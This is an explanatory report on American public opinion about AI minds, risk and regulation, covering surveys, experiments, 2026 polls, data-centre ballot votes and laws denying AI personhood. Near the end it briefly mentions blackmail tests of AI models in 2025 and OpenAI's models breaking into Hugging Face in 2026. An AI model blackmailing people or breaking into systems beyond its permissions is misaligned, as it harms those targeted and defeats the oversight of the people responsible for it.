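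Hou and colleagues questioned people before and after they read articles about AI, and one group's articles warned of its dangers. But their closest question to machine minds was about how much responsibility an AI has for harm, compared with its user and developer. Kestin and Soares compared people by how much they had already heard about the risk. Pauketat and colleagues did measure the general tendency to see human traits in things such as trees, but only after participants had read about Corion, and Corion was fictional.

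Field's study of 111 experts came closest to testing whether people who believe that future AI will be a mere tool react differently to warnings. The experts rated statements about AI's goals and drives for self-preservation, read one of four texts, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article about preventing the misuse of AI. About 28 experts read each text, of whom perhaps ten believed that future AI would be a mere tool, too few to tell whether they reacted differently from the rest.

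## Do beliefs about machine minds change support for regulation?

Beliefs about machine minds probably have only a small effect on whether people want governments to restrict AI. People who see AI as dangerous support restrictions much more than people who don't. But learning that a machine acts on its own makes people only slightly more worried, and only some of that worry is likely to affect their views on policy. Beliefs about a machine's feelings may matter more for rules that protect AI from people.

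### Fear of AI and support for limits

The best evidence on how fear of AI relates to policy views comes from a one-off AIMS survey about AI safety, which 1,099 American adults took in the summer of 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used it to examine who wanted AI slowed down or partly banned. The study measured perceived risk with the three AIMS statements about harm from AI and a fourth that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

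The survey measured support for two kinds of policy on the same scale. The first was slowing AI through public campaigns and government regulation. The second was banning smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and sentience in robots or AIs. Average support was 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for bans, both a little below "somewhat agree".

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how support for slowing AI and for bans differed with perceived risk among people who matched on age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics, contact with AI, and trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself. One standard deviation more perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more support for bans.

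The second figure equals about 0.96 points on the seven-point scale (0.59 × 1.63), because the standard deviation of support for bans was 1.63. Two women of the same age and politics might trust governments, companies and AI equally, but one might give the four risk statements an average rating of 4 and the other 5.6, which is one standard deviation higher. The regression predicts that the second woman's support for bans will be almost a full point higher, roughly the distance from neutral to "somewhat agree".

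Perceived risk also predicted support for regulation far better than demographics did. Demographics and contact with AI accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6 per cent for bans. Adding the three kinds of trust raised these figures to 28 and 20 per cent, and then adding perceived risk raised both to 46 per cent.

The role of politics may have changed since 2023. That year, conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did, though the difference was much smaller among people who saw the same amount of risk. By 2026, far more Democrats than Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

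The main table of results probably contains a copying error. It gives a coefficient of 0.16 for contact with AI, which would mean that people with more contact were more supportive of slowing AI down. But that number and its test statistic are identical to those for trust in government, and in a second version of the analysis the coefficient for contact was −0.03.

### Trust in governments and trust in AI

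Support for slowing AI and for bans was higher among people who trusted government more and lower among people who trusted AI technology more. One standard deviation more trust in government was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.12 more for bans. The same difference in trust in AI technology was associated with 0.18 less support for slowing AI and 0.16 less for bans. People who trusted AI companies more were also less supportive of slowing AI, but trust in companies had no clear link with support for bans after controlling for perceived risk. People may be more willing to accept rules if they think governments can enforce them, and may see less need for rules if they think the technology is safe.

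However, people who trusted governments more were not keener on regulation overall. When Bullock and colleagues looked at a question that simply asked how much people trusted governments as part of the AI system, those with more trust were *less* supportive of slowing AI (*r* = −0.28) and of bans (*r* = −0.20). The positive link appears only in comparisons between people who trust AI equally. An invented group of 100 people shows how this can happen:

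| Whom they trust | People | Average support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Neither governments nor AI | 40 | 5.2 |
| Governments only | 10 | 5.5 |
| AI only | 10 | 4.0 |
| Both | 40 | 4.3 |

Both among people who trust AI and among people who distrust it, those who trust governments support bans by 0.3 points more. Yet average support is lower among the 50 people who trust governments (4.54) than among the 50 who don't (4.96), because most people who trust governments also trust AI, and people who trust AI support bans less. In the real survey, the two kinds of trust were also correlated (*r* = 0.62).

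The summary that "individuals with higher trust in government favor regulation" is easy to misread because the measure behind it is only partly about trust. Two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used the plain trust question instead, the coefficient fell to 0.08 for both kinds of policy. Believing that regulation can work may matter more to people's support than trusting those in charge of it.

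### Why one survey cannot show cause

The survey recorded fears about AI and policy views at the same time, so it cannot show whether making people more afraid of AI would make them support bans. Someone who already wants to ban AI because it threatens their job may agree with any statement that makes it sound harmful. A general dislike of new technology could also produce both the fear and the support for bans. The regression adjusts for age and politics, but it cannot adjust for factors that were not measured.

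Some people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of what they say. The average was 4.90 for the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 for the opposite statement. If everyone had answered consistently, the second average would have been 3.10 (8 − 4.90), so people leaned slightly towards agreeing with both. For all four risk statements and all three bans, agreeing counted as fear or support, so this tendency would make fear and support for bans seem more closely linked than they are. The measure of support for slowing AI included the opposite statement, which cancels out some of this effect. That may be one reason its link with fear was weaker.

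Bullock and colleagues checked whether a single underlying tendency could explain most of the variation in people's answers. It explained 37 per cent, below the customary limit of 50, but they accept that this check is not conclusive. They call for experiments to find out what causes what.

A few experiments suggest that warnings can change views on policy, though perhaps not mainly through fear. In one by Heinrich and Witko, cited by Bullock and colleagues, presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. In the Oxford student's experiment, the article that frightened people most did not increase support for a federal regulator more than the others did.

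None of this evidence is about machine minds. The 2023 survey measured how much mind people saw in LLMs, but Bullock and colleagues left this out of their regression. In a separate report on the same data, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw more mind in LLMs were less supportive of bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Since their measure of mind included friendliness, people who gave high ratings may simply have liked LLMs.

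### From an independent machine to a ban

The Corion experiments are a better test because they randomly assigned who read about an independent machine. In all three experiments that varied independence, describing the machine as independent increased perceived harm but had no detectable effect on support for bans. A rough calculation shows that the experiments could easily have missed a real effect, so they don't establish that fear of independent machines has no effect on people's politics.

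In Experiment 1, reading about the independent Corion raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations. Perceived harm correlated at 0.51 with support for bans, so people who were one standard deviation above average on perceived harm tended to be about half a standard deviation above average on support. If raising a person's perceived harm changes their support by as much as this difference between people, Corion's independence should have raised support for bans by 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The actual rise was 0.12.

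Average support rose by about 0.24 points on the seven-point scale, which was close to the prediction. But with 254 participants, a change of this size could easily have arisen by chance, and the margin of error ran from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.71. The table shows the same calculation for the other experiments, with the effects for Experiments 3 and 4 converted from the published test statistics.

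| Experiment and quality | Effect on perceived harm (*d*) | Correlation of harm with support for bans | Expected effect on support (*d*) | Actual effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomy | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3, autonomy | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.06, up or down |
| 4, autonomy | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.06 | less than 0.01 |
| 2, sentience | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

An experiment the size of the first would detect an effect of 0.14 only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 1,600 people. Experiment 4 had 1,451, but its expected effect was only 0.06, which would take more than 8,000 people to detect as reliably. Even if all three predictions for autonomy were exactly right, the experiments had roughly a 43 per cent chance of all missing the effect.

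Taken together, though, the results are weak evidence that the true effect is smaller than predicted. Weighted by sample size, the three predictions for autonomy average about 0.08. The actual effects average 0.03 at most, or slightly below zero if the difference in Experiment 3 was a decrease. The margin of error is about ±0.08, and the predictions are also imprecise, so the gap may be due to chance.

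The predictions also hold only if the whole correlation between fear and support for bans is causal. If only half of it is, the expected effects fall to about 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03, and these experiments had little chance of detecting effects that small.

Autonomy could also push people's views in two directions, because it increased both fear of AI and concern for how people treat AI. In the 2023 survey, people with more of this concern tended to support bans less. If the concern itself reduces support, it could offset part of the effect of fear.

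Another possible explanation, according to Pauketat and colleagues, is that knowing what a single AI can do has little effect on people's policy preferences. In other research they cite, learning what an AI had *done* changed people's judgments of AI in general, but Corion had done nothing alarming. They also note that their measures combined practical threats, such as lost jobs, with threats to people's sense of what makes humans special. Someone might fear an independent assistant for practical reasons and see no connection with a ban on robot-human hybrids.

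In Experiment 2, describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans by 0.30, about twice what the increase in perceived harm would predict. One of the three bans was on sentient AI, so participants may have had a reason besides fear to support it. The extra effect could also be due to chance, since it did not appear in the later experiments.

An effect of 0.14 would not be trivial in politics. If 60 per cent of people supported a ban and their views followed a bell curve, it would raise support to about 65 per cent, while an effect of 0.06 would raise it to about 62 per cent. But a description would have to raise perceived harm by about 0.4 to produce an effect of even 0.2 through fear alone, and no description of Corion raised it that much.

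### Support for a project that may create feelings

People who are told that an AI may have feelings care whether anyone is protecting it from pain. Dreksler and colleagues tested this in their 2024 survey by asking people to imagine working at a technology company in 2034. In the scenario, they came to believe that the company's largest AI model might have subjective experience after using it, talking to its engineers and doing their own research. They then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

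One group read nothing more. A second group read that the company had no safeguards or norms to make painful experiences less likely for the AI, and a third read that it had them. The table shows answers from the American public, with about 250 people per group. The remaining respondents were neutral or did not know.

| What people read about safeguards | Support the project | Oppose it | Average |
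|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 34% | 0.04 |
| The company has none | 21% | 60% | −0.70 |
| The company has them | 48% | 30% | 0.25 |

Support was more than twice as high with safeguards as without them. The gap of 0.95 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation, is far larger than any effect of the Corion descriptions on support for bans. AI researchers who answered the same question responded similarly, averaging 0.54 with safeguards and −0.60 without.

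Learning that there were no safeguards lowered the public's average by 0.74 points, compared with people who had read nothing about safeguards. Learning that safeguards existed raised it by only 0.21 points, which could be due to chance. People who read nothing about safeguards may have assumed that a company would take basic precautions, or may not have thought about the AI's pain at all.

This experiment shows that how an AI is treated affects people's judgment once they accept, even for the sake of a story, that it might have subjective experience. It does not show that believing in a machine's feelings changes support for a project, because all three groups read about this possibility and there was no comparison group.

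Some of the opposition may also have been unrelated to the AI's pain. People may have assumed that a company that takes no precautions for its AI would be careless with human safety too. A version in which the company protected people but not the AI would have helped separate the two concerns. The question was also about one company's project, and someone could oppose that project without wanting a law against it.

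### Protecting people and protecting AI

Different beliefs about machine minds give people reasons to support different laws. Someone who believes that machines act on their own has a reason to want protection from them, such as a law requiring companies to be able to shut down any AI system immediately, whether or not machines feel anything. Believing that machines feel is a reason to protect them, for example by banning experiments that might cause an AI pain, even if they are harmless. Researchers can't distinguish these reasons with a survey that asks only about "regulating AI".

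Some people may support a ban on sentient AI to avoid creating a dangerous rival, and others to avoid creating something that suffers. Bullock and colleagues say that the AIMS policy questions were partly inspired by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal for a moratorium on research that might produce artificial suffering. But most respondents have probably never heard of him, and their answers to the AIMS question don't show why they want a ban.

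In November 2026, 69 per cent of Americans with an opinion supported banning the creation of sentient AI, according to Sentience Institute. A larger share, 85 per cent, wanted AI to be subservient to humans, and one respondent described AI as "something that is not human to be controlled by humans". Only 51 per cent supported standards to protect the welfare of sentient AIs.

Yet these groups overlap. If 85 per cent want AI to be subservient and 64 per cent think sentient AIs deserve respect, at least 49 per cent must hold both views (85 + 64 − 100). By the same reasoning, at least 20 per cent want both a ban on sentient AI and welfare standards for it. These minimums are approximate because each percentage leaves out people with no opinion on that question. The views in each pair are compatible. Many people think a guide dog should obey its owner and be treated well, and someone can oppose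 creating sentient AI while wanting rules to protect any that exists.

The two kinds of rule still tend to attract different people. In the 2023 survey, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI supported bans more and a bill of rights for sentient AIs less. Those who cared more about how AI is treated showed the reverse pattern. Wanting AI to be subservient was not clearly linked to either fear of AI or concern for it. People may want machines to obey them simply because they think of machines as tools. But if nearly everyone in 2023 already wanted AI to be subservient, there would have been little variation for fear or concern to explain.

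Support for a ban on sentient AI also varies widely between surveys. In 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked whether governments should ban the development and deployment of AI systems with subjective experience, and 31 per cent of the public agreed while 41 per cent disagreed. Excluding people who were neutral or unsure, which roughly matches the AIMS method, raises agreement to about 43 per cent, still far below the AIMS figure. The difference may come from the samples, since Dreksler and colleagues used Prolific, or from the wording. "Sentience" may sound more threatening than "subjective experience" because many people take it to include free will.

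The other statements in that survey may also have affected the answers. Each person rated seven of 14 statements about such systems, and the 14 included milder policies than a ban. Of those who saw the statement about regulating such systems now, 66 per cent agreed with it. Someone who rates several policies together may agree only with the one they like best.

In the same survey, 59 per cent agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14 per cent disagreed. Those who agreed may have assumed that such a machine would also have plans of its own, as participants in the second Corion experiment seem to have done. Only 31 per cent wanted a government ban on such systems, so more than a quarter of the public must see them as more dangerous without supporting a ban.

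Even when people accept that an AI has experiences, they are readier to give it duties than freedom. Dreksler and colleagues asked what should follow if respondents were confident that an AI system had subjective experience:

| The AI system should | Share of the public who agree |
|---|---|
| treat all other beings well | 85% |
| be held accountable for its actions | 77% |
| have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% |
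| have some civil and political rights | 36% |
| be free to act without being under others' control | 33% |

Believing that a machine has feelings need not weaken support for controlling it. About half of the public would legally protect an AI with feelings from mistreatment, but half would also oppose letting it act freely. A campaign that convinced people that chatbots suffer might increase support for welfare rules without greatly reducing support for human control.

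Broad agreement on "safeguards" can hide this difference. In the same survey, 85 per cent of the public said developers should introduce safeguards now against the harms and risks of AI with subjective experience, but the statement did not specify who might be harmed. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people who want such policies are worried about humans, AI systems or both.

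## Does public concern lead governments to act?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but there is little direct evidence that public opinion has changed national policy. Concern led to action most clearly in November 2026, when local voters rejected data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Those votes were mainly about electricity bills, water and pollution.

### What the 2026 polls asked

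Five national polls between June and September 2026 found widespread unease, but they asked about different things. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about human survival and safety standards. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* asked about the pace of development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether the government had done enough. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked voters to choose between policies. The institute is an advocacy group, so it has an interest in finding strong support for regulation.

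| Poll | People and dates | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, released 30 September | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI down? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
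| CBS News | Published 18 September | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it, but do not stop it |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 adults, 16 June–19 July | Has the government done enough to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | Required safety standards or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |

The 73 per cent of people concerned about human survival includes both those who were very concerned and those who were only somewhat concerned. The figure is also weak evidence of what people believe about machine minds. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

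*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. About 42 per cent agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, and 33 per cent disagreed. People who agreed could still want strict rules, because humans might tell AI to do something terrible.

The AI Policy Institute's sample may be unusual. It found that 73 per cent of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. AP-NORC and Annenberg found the opposite pattern. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and in Annenberg's survey 47 per cent of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 or over. The questions differed, but the institute also used panels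 that anyone can join, whereas AP-NORC and Annenberg used panels recruited by random sampling. The large gaps the institute found between policies are more trustworthy than its exact percentages.

### Which answers survive a trade-off

Support for safety standards holds up when people must choose between policies, but support for stopping AI mostly doesn't. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. The AI Policy Institute offered voters a similar policy, a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, and varied the alternative:

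| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban or required safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Required or voluntary review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% |

The ban did well only when the alternative was to do nothing. Many people who say they support a pause therefore seem to want some protection, and accept a milder form when offered one. Quinnipiac's results fit this. Given four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Support for banning sentient AI in the AIMS survey might also shrink if respondents could choose strict rules instead.

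Support for safety standards also holds when the question mentions a drawback, as when Quinnipiac asked about standards "even if it slows down AI development". But if 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, most of them would presumably welcome a slowdown rather than see it as a drawback.

Competition with China is a harder test, because it is the reason President Trump gives for not slowing down. In a December 2025 survey of registered voters (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*), 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" is an attractive word, and the question didn't ask people to imagine that China had won. None of these questions asked people to give up something of their own, such as a free chatbot or part of their pension savings.

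### How much AI counts in an election

Few Americans seem to vote mainly on AI. In the November 2026 midterm elections, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. That leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI. Economic issues also came first in NBC's exit polls (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026).

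These rankings may understate the influence of AI, since a voter can care about AI without ranking it first, and someone who fears losing their job to a machine might answer "the economy". The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

A policy can have huge support and still win few votes for a politician who backs it. Suppose that 860 of 1,000 voters support a safety law and 90 oppose it. If one in 100 supporters and one in ten opponents would change their vote over the law, a politician who backs it gains about nine votes and loses nine. Campaign money could then matter more to the politician than the law's popularity.

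People who care a lot about AI may still not know which party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), worries about self-driving trucks and mentions the film *Terminator*, but says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

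### Why the parties have been slow to fight over AI

Politicians may have little to gain from making AI a divisive issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. In one version, the politician promised to promote the technology because it would create jobs, and in another, to protect workers because it would destroy jobs. In a balanced version, the politician promised both because the future was uncertain. A comparison group read no statement.

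Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the statements. In the comparison group, 64 per cent wanted intervention and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
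|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No reliable change |

Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI makes people less willing to take political action holds for the optimistic and balanced statements, though the effects are small, but not for the pessimistic statement. The pessimistic statement, which is the most like a warning, increased demand for intervention the most and did not discourage people from signing.

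The statements also did not polarize people. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the pessimistic statement increased worry about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements both increased the share who chose the balanced one. These results would discourage a politician who wants to rally one side against the other. Battiston and colleagues add that nobody knows who will gain or lose from AI in the long run, so parties cannot tell which voters to court.

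Many people did not do what they said they would. About 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 per cent then signed one on Change.org. The link came at the end of the survey, when many people probably just wanted to finish.

The experiment is weaker evidence about AI safety because its statements were about jobs and the economy. It also predates the blackmail tests of 2025 and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026. A warning about machines that escape human control might divide people differently.

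More recent polls suggest that Democrats and Republicans in the United States agree more about the risks of AI than about what the government should do. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans put AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories. In the Annenberg poll of summer 2026, 80 per cent of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58 per cent of Republicans. AP-NORC found a similar gap over whether AI is developing too fast (76 versus 54 per cent). The parties may differ more on regulation because people who are asked about it are also judging the government in office.

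AI is still less divisive than most issues. In an earlier survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, sees "real potential rewards to either party" if it can convince the public it has the right approach.

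### Laws that say what a machine is

State laws that deny AI legal personhood are the policies most directly concerned with machine minds. Idaho and Utah have passed such laws. Ohio's bill, which would also declare AI non-sentient, had not become law when AI Frontiers reviewed these measures in 2026.

These measures fit public opinion, since most Americans with an opinion on legal rights for AI oppose them, but this does not show that public opinion produced the measures. Utah's 2024 law, like Idaho's 2022 law, covers nature as well as AI, and denies personhood to plants, bodies of water and the weather. Lawmakers in both states seem to have been at least as worried about rights for nature as about rights for machines.

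A growing belief that machines have feelings cannot explain the newer bills either, because the share of Americans who think some AI is sentient has not risen since 2021. Legislators may be trying to act before the belief spreads. Whether or not AI has feelings, they also have a practical reason to deny it personhood, which is to stop companies from blaming their products for harm.

Public opinion on responsibility is harder to interpret. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 65 per cent agreed that generative AI "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions". Taken literally, this would require the law to treat AI as responsible for its own conduct, which the personhood laws are meant to prevent. But many respondents probably meant that somebody should be held liable when AI does harm, and would be satisfied if that were the company.

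### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety, with President Trump. The accord has nothing to do with whether machines feel. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

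Trump had a political motive to act. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders. But nobody seems to have published direct evidence that public opinion influenced the accord, such as an official's account.

The most striking polls came too late to influence it. Quinnipiac released its figure of 73 per cent the day after the signing, and AP-NORC published its results in October. Earlier polls had shown that people wanted more regulation. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026.

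General concern about AI had also been high for years without leading to such an accord. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026. Concern alone does not explain why the government acted when it did.

Events in the summer of 2026 better explain the timing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and by September even the leaders of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. These events may have influenced officials directly or worried the public, who then pressured officials. Pew's latest survey took place before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so it could not have recorded any rise in concern that followed.

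The accord is also weaker than what the public seems to want. In June, voters preferred required review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent, but the companies' commitments are voluntary. If public opinion influenced the accord, it may have encouraged the government to act without determining the accord's terms.

### The votes against data centres

Voters had more direct power over data centres. On 3 November 2026 they decided 41 local measures in ten states, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Beyond those places, too, large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*.

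These votes should not count as fear of machine minds, because opponents of data centres mainly cite utility bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers*, 2026). In a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* reports that 72 per cent of opponents cited electricity costs and 64 per cent water use.

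Opposition to data centres has also grown without a matching rise in pessimism about AI. Annenberg ran surveys in early 2026 and again that summer, with 1,241 people answering both. Across the full samples, opposition to a local data centre rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

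Some people who oppose data centres may be objecting partly to AI itself. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 per cent of voters would ban local data centres if the alternative had no AI rules, but only 38 per cent would if the alternative came with safety requirements and other protections. These protections included retraining for workers but not lower bills or lower water use. The 19-point drop suggests that rules about AI matter to some opponents, though others may just have liked the idea of a compromise.

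The ballot measures also show how concern can become policy without deciding an election. A resident who cares most about the price of food can still vote against a data centre without working out which party is better on AI. Voters did not get a similar vote on whether companies should test their models for dangerous behaviour.

### Do official statements change what people believe?

Governments may also influence public beliefs about AI, but there is very little evidence of how much. A law declaring that AI isn't sentient might reassure people, or make them wonder why anyone thought it was necessary. No published study seems to have tested this. Even when people were told that fictional experts all agreed, it had only a modest effect on their ratings of a machine's feelings, and they may take legislators less seriously than experts. National belief has stayed level since the first state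 laws passed, but that is little evidence of the laws' effect, because most Americans live in other states and have probably never heard of them.

Battiston and colleagues provide better evidence of how politicians' statements affect public opinion. Reading a statement by an invented politician changed participants' demand for intervention by up to 6.7 points, but the effect had disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later. Participants had read only one statement, by a politician they didn't know, so the result may not apply to a real president, who can repeat a message for years.

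Americans may also take their opinion of AI from the party they support. Rutgers reports that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, after Trump had returned to office, the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. Republicans may have warmed to AI, and Democrats cooled on it, because Trump promoted it. But Democrats may instead have lost faith in how the new government would oversee AI. The question also measured confidence in AI, not belief that it has a mind. In both parties, most people still wanted strict rules (62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans).
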